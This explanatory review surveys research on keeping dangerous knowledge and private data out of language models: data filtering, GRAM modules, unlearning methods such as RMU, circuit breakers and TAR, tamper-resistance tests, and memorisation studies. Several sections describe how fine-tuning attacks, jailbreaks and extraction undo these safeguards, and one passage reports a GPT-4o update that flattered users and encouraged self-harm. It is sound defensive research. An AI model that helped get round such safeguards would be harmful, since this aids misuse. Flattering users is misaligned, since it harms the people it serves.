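The method makes the model worse at predicting the removed text. The constant c sets the strength of this effect, and was 5 for the smaller models and 3 for the largest. Training algorithms keep running averages of past steps, and the method works properly only if each of the two kinds of step has its own averages. When both kinds shared the same averages, the models at first seemed far more ignorant, but nearly all of the extra ignorance vanished within a few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also badly damaged the models' knowledge of biology.

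Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because even small models learn a measurable amount of it. They removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and used the most medical quarter of the removed documents for suppression. Then they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took. Token filtering removes individual medical words instead of whole documents. RMU is an unlearning method that the researchers applied to the filtered model after pretraining.

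| Parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression made the attacker do about 20 times as much work as filtering alone did, and this advantage grew with every increase in size. General performance hardly changed. Performance in biology, the subject closest to the dangerous material that the researchers wanted to keep, fell somewhat more than under filtering alone but less than under token filtering.

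Two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining, though, and every model in the study eventually reached the threshold. Filtering alone failed here after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 300 million, but the two studies set the attacker very different goals. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, so an attacker training a filtered model on PubMed text could probably catch up largely by teaching it the style of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues required correct answers to specific questions. When Glarou and Jaggi ran a longer attack on their two largest models, the suppressed models still did worse on medical exam questions than the filtered ones at the end, but by then token filtering had kept the knowledge out just as well as suppression.

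The number of tokens a safeguard withstands means little unless we know how it was tested. The ratios within each study are more trustworthy, and they consistently favour acting during pretraining. It is unknown whether the factor of 20 would hold for weapons knowledge or for a model a hundred times larger.

### Lost science and removable parameters

A cautious filter discards useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. More than half of what it would discard is therefore harmless, and much of that is probably biology. Filtering was found to do no damage outside biology, but someone developing a vaccine needs a model that knows biology. O'Brien and colleagues regard this as an engineering problem that better classifiers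 can solve. Better classifiers would keep more of the harmless documents, but a paper on how a virus spreads may be useful to both a vaccine developer and an attacker, and a classifier can only keep it for both or remove it for both.

Shilov and colleagues' method trains the model on such text but confines what it learns from it to parameters that developers can delete. In a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, they reserved a small part of each layer for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters changed. For a sample of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. On the remaining text, the whole network trained as usual. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

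This method handles mislabelled documents better than filtering does. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, even unlabelled biology text tends to change that part most, because it already responds to biology. A smaller experiment measured the effect by trying to remove Spanish from a bilingual model when a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. If a filter had missed the same documents, the model would have trained on all 144 million tokens.

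The Wikipedia model needed fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology to regain the lost ability, compared with 13 million after unlearning with RMU. A strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science worked equally well, but left the model weaker in those subjects. The new method needed about 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

A developer might also want different versions for different customers, such as one with advanced virology for a vetted laboratory and one without it for everyone else. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this purpose, because every version needs its own expensive training run. The post describes GRAM, a method that researchers at AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. With four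 subjects, each switched on or off, one training run gives 16 versions.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested GRAM with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. In an 800-million-parameter model, virology papers always updated the virology module and updated the shared weights about half the time. Switching a module off removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and the model resisted a small fine-tuning attack, of about 500,000 tokens, about as well as a filtered model. Producing five versions with GRAM took a fifth of the computation needed to train five filtered models. The results held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

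Their compute ratio also shows how much a model can learn about a subject from other training data. It is the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model needs to predict text on the subject equally well. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as the fully trained unfiltered model, and 0 would mean it had learned nothing that helps. In a test on children's stories sorted by topic, a model trained without stories about deadlines reached 0.65 on those stories, and GRAM with its deadline module switched off reached 0.61. The ratios were this high because most of what helps to predict a story about a deadline is ordinary English. The gap with the unfiltered model widened in larger models, probably because more of what they learn about a subject is specific to it.

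GRAM's advantage was clearest when Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data. Its average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, while the ratio for filtered models rose to 0.85 because the filter let all unlabelled documents through. This matters in practice because nobody can label trillions of tokens reliably.

These results all come from predicting text, and nobody has shown that the separation survives the later stages of training that turn a model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues also warn that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts ("experts") for each token,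 by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can remove.

### Filtering a skill

Hacking overlaps with programming in this way, and in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

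Moonshot also built a version without these cuts, allowing a rare controlled comparison on a model of nearly three trillion parameters. On an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

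The filter therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training still raised the score by 48 points, when it would have raised it by 57 without the filter, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the gain. Filtering arguably succeeded if the aim was only to stay behind the best models available, since DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. It did little to keep hacking skill from the public. The UK AI Security Institute later tested the released model on simulated computer networks. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filtered model matched a closed model that had been at the frontier in June, on three new networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

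The most likely explanation is that most of the skill did not come from text about hacking. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, notice where it behaves unexpectedly, write a program, run it and try again when it fails. Fixing a bug takes the same abilities. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a demanding test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5. A developer who removed all the data that taught the model these abilities would no longer have a capable coding agent to sell. By contrast, the facts in a virology paper appear in few other places, so removing a few per cent of documents can keep most of those facts out of the training data.

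Kimi is an imperfect test of pretraining on filtered data, however, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Any hacking text in K3's pretraining data had already affected the weights, so removing such text could affect only later training. A model never trained on hacking text might have scored lower. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that Moonshot published a launch post and not a technical report, so outsiders can't tell how much data it removed or how it chose what to remove.

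GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't settle the question either. Roland and colleagues trained it on research papers and measured how well the model predicted other research papers. A model that predicts computer security papers poorly may still be able to break into a computer.

### Dangerous text that arrives later

Even a perfect filter controls only what is in a model's training data. A user can paste a scientific paper into the prompt, and an agent with a search tool can find one. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a paper. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use the abstract, so the two methods partly cover each other's weaknesses. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the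 abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness as filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, the attacker usually can too, so the model adds little. This is a fair answer for a 6.9-billion-parameter model that can look up a fact in an abstract. It is weaker for a model that can read forty papers, notice that two of them contradict each other and explain the difference to a beginner. O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models become more capable. He thinks a robust solution would also have to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt, and that the science for this does not yet exist.

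The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model. A company could leave virology out of the training data and give the model access to virology papers only when a trusted user is asking. The vaccine developer would get most of the help she needs, and the company could withdraw that access at any time.

### The argument for keeping bad data in

Some researchers also object to filtering because a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. Both groups suggested that a model resists harmful behaviour better if it has some understanding of it.

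O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on models from the first study. Unlike the models filtered for biology, these filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no specialised knowledge. A model can pick up the tendency from almost any text about people, and filtering then mainly removes examples that later training could have used to correct it. The details of a laboratory technique, however, come from a small number of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on those documents can't easily reconstruct the details.

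This explanation fits the results so far, but it is a conjecture. The studies used different models, filters and attacks, and nobody has yet compared two otherwise identical models, one trained without the toxic text and the other without the technical text. If the explanation is right, a developer should filter out papers on making pathogens more dangerous but keep the abusive forum posts, and rely on post-training to teach the model not to imitate them.

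## Can a trained model be made to forget, even when others can alter it?

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who later discovers that a model has learned too much about pathogens would have to clean the data and retrain from scratch. Unlearning changes the finished model instead. Researchers first studied it as a way to honour people's legal right to have their data erased, and later applied it to dangerous knowledge.

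### Two aims in one loss

An unlearning method needs two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as papers on making viruses more transmissible. The retain set contains what it should keep, such as encyclopedia articles. Training then minimises

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The first term is low when the model does badly on the forget set, the second is low when it still works normally on the retain set, and α sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the problem would be trivial, since a network with random weights contains no dangerous knowledge.

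The obvious forget loss reverses ordinary training by rewarding the model for predicting the forget set badly. But there is no limit to how badly a model can predict, so training on this loss can keep damaging it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried LLMU, a method of this kind, on the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr. Zephyr's score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 out of 10 to 1.00, the lowest possible mark.

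Their own method works on activations instead of predictions. They first called it CUT, and a later version goes by the name RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). The loss in the first version was

L = E‖M(x) − M₀(x) − c·u‖² + α · E‖M(z) − M₀(z)‖²

M(x) is the model's activations at one layer when it reads a passage x from the forget set, M₀ is the activations at the same layer in a frozen copy of the original model, and z is a passage from the retain set. E is the average over passages. The vector u is meant to point towards ignorance. It equals the activations for a prompt describing the model as a novice in some dangerous subject, minus those for a prompt describing it as an expert. The constant c sets how far to push. At the start M equals M₀, so the second term is zero and the first is c²‖u‖². Training then shifts the activations on dangerous text by about c·u while holding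 those on retain-set passages in place. RMU replaces this target with a fixed random direction of large magnitude.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues wrote the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark, which covers biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The first version had 4,157 questions, and later versions have 3,668. O'Brien and colleagues later used the biology questions to test filtering. The question writers built the benchmark around the stages of an attack and withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions are representative of the withheld ones.

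Unlearning cut Zephyr's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, the model also lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which nurses and network administrators need. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the safety gain would justify the loss.

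### Interrupting a harmful answer from inside

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended this idea from dangerous subjects to harmful answers in general. Their main loss is

L_reroute = max(0, cos(M(x), M₀(x)))

This time x is the text of a harmful answer. The cosine between the old and new activations starts at 1, meaning they point in the same direction, and training lowers it to 0, meaning they are at right angles. A retain loss protects ordinary conversation and existing refusals. Its weight starts at zero and rises to equal that of the rerouting loss by the end of training.

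Refusal training mostly changes the opening words of an answer. Circuit breakers respond to the harmful text itself, so a model that has started to comply tends to start producing nonsense partway through. Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Circuit breakers reduced the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the model's conversation score barely changed.

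Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but uses them to simulate an attack. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two parts: lower layers f, which turn a request x into activations, and upper layers g, which turn activations into an answer. Training alternates between two problems:

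- The simulated attacker chooses a small disturbance δ to minimise ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y⁻).
- The developer adjusts the weights to minimise ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y⁺).

Here y⁻ is a harmful answer, y⁺ is a refusal, and the loss ℓ is low when the model gives an answer high probability. The model therefore learns to refuse even when something has pushed its internal state towards complying. Searching for a disturbance to that state takes far less computation than searching for a sequence of words with the same effect; an earlier method that searched for words needed over 700 times as much. Sheshadri and colleagues combined their method with other safety training in Llama-3-8B, which cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 48.8% to 6.8% and lowered the model's general knowledge score from 63.8% to 61.3%.

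All of these attacks left the weights alone. Someone who can train the model further has many more options.

### Erased or hidden?

Li and colleagues had evidence that the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained to read the answers to WMDP questions from the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. But such classifiers can find information only if the model stores it in a simple form.

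The relearning test is stricter. If a little further training restores an ability far faster than a model could learn it from scratch, the ability was still in the weights. Suppose a model has unlearned the dates of 1,000 obscure treaties. A tester teaches it 800 of them again and then asks about the other 200. Nobody can work out the date of one treaty from the dates of the rest, so if the model now gets the 200 right, those dates must still have been in its weights.

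Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran a test of this kind on facts that models had learned in pretraining. Training on some of the facts brought accuracy on the others back to 88% of its level before unlearning. They also warn against the common shortcut of testing unlearning on facts taught by fine-tuning. Such facts may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so the shortcut can make a method look better than it is. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even training on unrelated data almost completely restored the performance of models treated with RMU or LLMU.

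These methods therefore mostly hide knowledge. That can still be useful in a hosted model, and Li and colleagues meant developers to use unlearning there and reserve the original model for approved researchers. Hiding knowledge is much less useful once the weights are public.

### Training against a simulated attacker

One response is to include the attacker in the training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method TAR, for tampering attack resistance. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, and minimises

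λ₁ · E[L_safe(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after an attacker fine-tunes them, and E averages over several kinds of attack. L_safe is low if the attacked model is still safe, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between safety and general ability.

Each round has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how safe the fine-tuned copy still is and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will stay safer after fine-tuning. Calculating this adjustment exactly would require tracing its effect through all 64 steps. TAR approximates it by calculating which change would make the fine-tuned copy safer and applying that change to the original. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds.

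The choice of L_safe mattered a great deal. Rewarding the attacked copy for predicting dangerous text as badly as possible taught the model to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the simulated attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertainty instead, so that the copy spread its predictions over many possible tokens, eventually produced a defence that worked throughout the simulated attack.

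They then tried 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, on Llama-3-8B models with different safeguards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Dangerous biology before attacks | Dangerous biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

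TAR held up far better than the others, but it lowered general knowledge scores by nearly 13 points and was less reliable against kinds of fine-tuning not included in the simulation. It was also less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The rate was highest for the model with circuit breakers, at 84.8%, although circuit breakers had stopped nearly all attacks that didn't change the weights.

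Outside testers have been harder on all these methods. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences such as circuit breakers, latent adversarial training or TAR. It tried nine kinds of tampering, searched 40 settings for each, and counted only results that kept at least 90% of the model's general ability. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully and convincingly harmful). Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on a demanding knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

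In these results, none of the defences kept a tampered model refusing. But the grader judged whether answers were specific and convincing, not whether they were correct, so the results don't show that the tampered models could help build a weapon.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider evidence and found that attackers have consistently undone leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of training steps. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in independent tests the best have lasted only several hundred steps. One likely reason is that developers train against a narrow range of attacks. By comparison, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted about 10,000 steps. These step counts are only roughly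 comparable, because studies differ in how much text each step covers and how strongly it changes the weights. Casper and colleagues also point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

A model can stop refusing harmful requests even when nobody is attacking it. For example, a garden centre might fine-tune a model on 10,000 customer questions about roses and compost, each with a good answer. The data is harmless, but it contains no refusals, so the training only rewards the model for answering.

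Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, measured the effect by fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 11% of a set of direct harmful requests before fine-tuning and 61.75% afterwards. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar collection, raised the rate to 80.5%. The damage depends on the model as well as the data, since Alpaca raised the rate for the slightly older Llama-3-8B only from 12.75% to 23.75%.

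The fine-tuned model might no longer recognise a harmful request, or it might recognise one and answer anyway. Zhang and colleagues identified one direction in the model's activations that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model is complying. The two were nearly at right angles in the middle layers, which suggests that the model handles harmfulness and compliance separately. After fine-tuning on harmless data, activations on harmful requests were still clearly different from those on harmless ones, but they had moved a long way towards compliance. The model could therefore still recognise harmful requests but had become more likely to answer them.

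This fits the earlier finding that refusals depend on a small part of the network and on the first few words of an answer. A change that makes helpful openings slightly more likely for all requests can be enough to make the model answer harmful ones instead of refusing.

### What a company that sells fine-tuning can do

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's computers. The company can inspect the data first, control the training and test the result. An ordinary moderation classifier would find nothing wrong with the garden centre's data, so DataShield looks for examples that would make the model more compliant. It gives each example the score

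s = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

The vector v is the compliance direction, which the researchers computed from 100 harmful requests by subtracting the average activations on refusals from those on harmful answers. h(y′) is the model's average activations on the customer's answer, and h(y) is its average activations on the answer it would have given. A high score means the customer's answer is much more compliant than the model's own. Generating an answer for every example would be slow, so DataShield estimates h(y) from the activations at the end of the question.

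Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the data cut the harmful-answer rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 61.75% to 32.5% with Alpaca, and from 80.5% to 47% with Dolly. This was better than any other method in the comparison, but the model still gave about three or four times as many harmful answers as before fine-tuning. A stricter filter can lower the rate further. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 2% of the requests after training on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the lowest scores, compared with 37% after training on 1,000 random ones. But filtering discards some of the customer's data. Long answers to open-ended questions tend to do the most damage, and those may be what the garden centre wants its model to learn.

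Hostile customers are a harder problem, because they can design training data to pass a company's checks. The company should also test the finished model on harmful requests and compare its responses with the original model's. This catches a model that has become less likely to refuse in general, but it can miss a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

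Tamper-resistant training may be more useful here than it is for open weights. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weak attack, with no more than 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, with settings tuned for this attack, reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 from the same starting score for Llama-3-8B. Booster did almost nothing against a full-strength attack. Unlike the publisher of an open model, a company that controls how customers train its model can keep them close to the weak attack by limiting the length of training and screening out most harmful examples.

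### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model loses control of the filters, can't see what people use the model for, and can't take it back. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards and made those versions available.

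Testing the model as released therefore gives little evidence of what an attacker could do with it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers removed the model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

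They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of four biology tests and worse on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of the open model DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training for that skill.

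The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking ability. On simulated computer networks, both it and o3 failed every task when given no hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They probably overstated the added danger, because they didn't give rival open models the same harmful training. But they used limited training data and simple tools, so an attacker with better ones might get more harmful capability out of the model.

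The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining and had made no such reduction for o4-mini. This result is less encouraging for filtering, though halving the data on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it.

Such tests were rare when Casper and colleagues surveyed the documentation of ten widely downloaded open model families in October 2025. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, and no developer mentioned tamper-resistant training, although some may have used it without saying so. *TamperBench*, from 2026, is only partly comparable, because it covers older models with at most 70 billion parameters and measures whether they will answer harmful requests, not how much an attacker would gain. OpenAI's hacking results are also an outdated guide to what open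 models can do. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that had been at the frontier a few months earlier, so worst-case tests matter more for a model like that than they did for gpt-oss.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release argue that it spreads the benefits of AI and keeps a few companies from controlling it. Open release also helps safety research. After DeepSeek published R1, independent researchers could study the inside of a model close to the frontier, which they can't do through a company's interface. Supporters add that a new release does little to help attackers if a similar model is already available.

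Critics reply that a developer can correct a mistake in a hosted model but not in one that people have already copied. The argument about similar models also has a weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last open one, small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous level even though no single release appears to add much. They therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well as added risk.

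The disagreement depends partly on facts that nobody has established. If attackers can get the same help from hosted models despite the safeguards, open release adds less danger than critics fear. Casper and colleagues think the size of this extra risk is unclear. They accept that some models might enable serious misuse if released openly, and that keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. They favour releasing models in stages, first to a small group and later to everyone, so that developers can find problems while they can still withdraw the model. Staged release does not help with an ability that someone discovers or adds only after the weights are public.

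## How can training data be kept from leaking out of a model?

Filtering and unlearning suit subjects that a developer can name in advance, such as virology. But personal data turns up in text on every subject, and one line of it can hurt someone. A model can't reproduce most of its training text, but it can repeat some passages, which researchers call memorisation.

Training data can leak in two ways. In extraction, someone gets the model to reproduce a passage from the data. In membership inference, someone learns only that a particular record was in the data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its HIV patients. Anyone who can show that a man's record was among them has learned that he has HIV, even if the model never reproduces any of the record.

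### Telling memory from good guessing

Memorisation is hard to prove because a capable model can sometimes guess text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, could complete Wikipedia passages word for word. When the missing ending was ten tokens long, the model completed 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages that weren't in it, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction.

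They turned this comparison into a statistical test. A tester scores a suspect passage by the probability the model gives it, scores N similar passages that were certainly not in the training data, and calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as the suspect one, p is 0.001, and good guessing is an unlikely explanation. A large p doesn't rule out memorisation, because this test may not reveal it. For the same reason, failing to extract personal data from a model doesn't show that it contains none.

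Membership inference seems difficult for pretraining data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to compare models that had seen a document with models that hadn't. They scored the attack by the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 for models of various sizes that went through a standard amount of data once. Training a small model twice on half the data raised its score from 0.62 to 0.74. Few attackers could train so many models, so their attacks would probably do worse. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could identify a document as training data and how easily they could extract it, so a test for one kind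 of leak can't replace a test for the other.

### What makes memorisation likelier

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted made-up biographies and other passages in training data, varying the number of copies at random from none to 256. More copies led to more memorisation, and a model with eight billion parameters needed fewer copies to memorise a passage than one with a billion. After 16 copies, a tester who had most of a biography could almost always recover a missing detail from the larger model, but a tester who had only the name did much worse. Earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, summarised in *Merlin* (2026), found that memorisation grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10.

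Using a larger corpus and placing sensitive data early in training can reduce the risk. The same number of copies of a planted text had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, and a model trained on the planted text only in the first quarter of its training had forgotten it by the end. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend putting sensitive data early. This advice is of limited use for a web crawl, because a developer who knew which documents were sensitive could usually leave them out.

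### What testers have recovered from deployed models

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages from a language model, some of them rare and sensitive. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT, which showed that post-training had not removed it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes both results and a 2025 study that reconstructed some books almost completely from open-weight models.

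Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Extracting the text required a jailbreak for Claude and GPT-4.1, but not for the other two. Each figure is the best result for that model, and the settings differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. Most of the tests on eleven books in copyright recovered 10% or less.

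Famous novels are close to a worst case for memorization, because so many copies and quotations of them are online. A phone number that appeared on one web page is far less likely to be memorized. The tests show that commercial models with safeguards can still have memorized very long passages, but they don't measure how much personal data a stranger could extract. Developers have also replaced the tested models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

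### Removing duplicates

Repeated text is a major cause of memorisation, so developers can start by removing duplicates before training. According to *Merlin*, Lee and colleagues showed in 2022 that removing exact duplicates cuts word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

A program that looks for identical strings will miss a biography that another website copied with a few words changed. Such near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found that they are also common in the Pile, a widely used training set. Of the passages that appeared 32 times, 10% also had more than 32 near-duplicates.

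Looser matching would catch more of these, but it would miss a fact that several people have stated in their own words. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply the personal details. With many versions of each biography, the larger model was even better at answering from a name alone than the one trained on identical copies. Deduplication also doesn't stop a model from memorising a passage from a single copy.

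### Masking personal data

Developers can also search the training text for personal data and replace it with placeholders. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared three detectors on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. On the unfamiliar text, a Qwen language model had the best overall score but missed 22.3% of people's names. SpaCy, a conventional language-processing library, missed 4.9% of names, and Microsoft's Presidio found every US social security number and internet address, so combining detectors would help. The true miss rates are probably higher, because a name counted as found if the detector caught any part of it.

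The more documents a person appears in, the more likely a detector is to miss their name at least once. If it misses 22.3% of names and its errors are independent, a name that appears in three documents has a 53% chance (1 − 0.777³) of remaining visible in at least one.

Detectors can do much worse on the details that people most want to hide. On the most sensitive category in *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio found 7% of the items, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. A social security number has a fixed format that a program can look for, but people can describe an illness in many different ways. Detectors also remove harmless text. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio left some personal data visible in medical and legal records. It also masked words that weren't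 personal, which makes the data less useful for training.

Even if every name were detected and masked, some people would still be identifiable. For example, a sentence about the only vet in a small village points to one person without naming her. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Union's data protection board, data is anonymous only if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person, a standard that masked text often won't meet.

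### Refusals and output filters

Models can also be trained to refuse requests for private details, such as a stranger's home address. This stops casual requests, but the memorised text stays in the weights. Two of the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested had similar refusals for books, but one still produced nearly a whole novel. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) found that fine-tuning could undo such protections in three leading models, which then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books.

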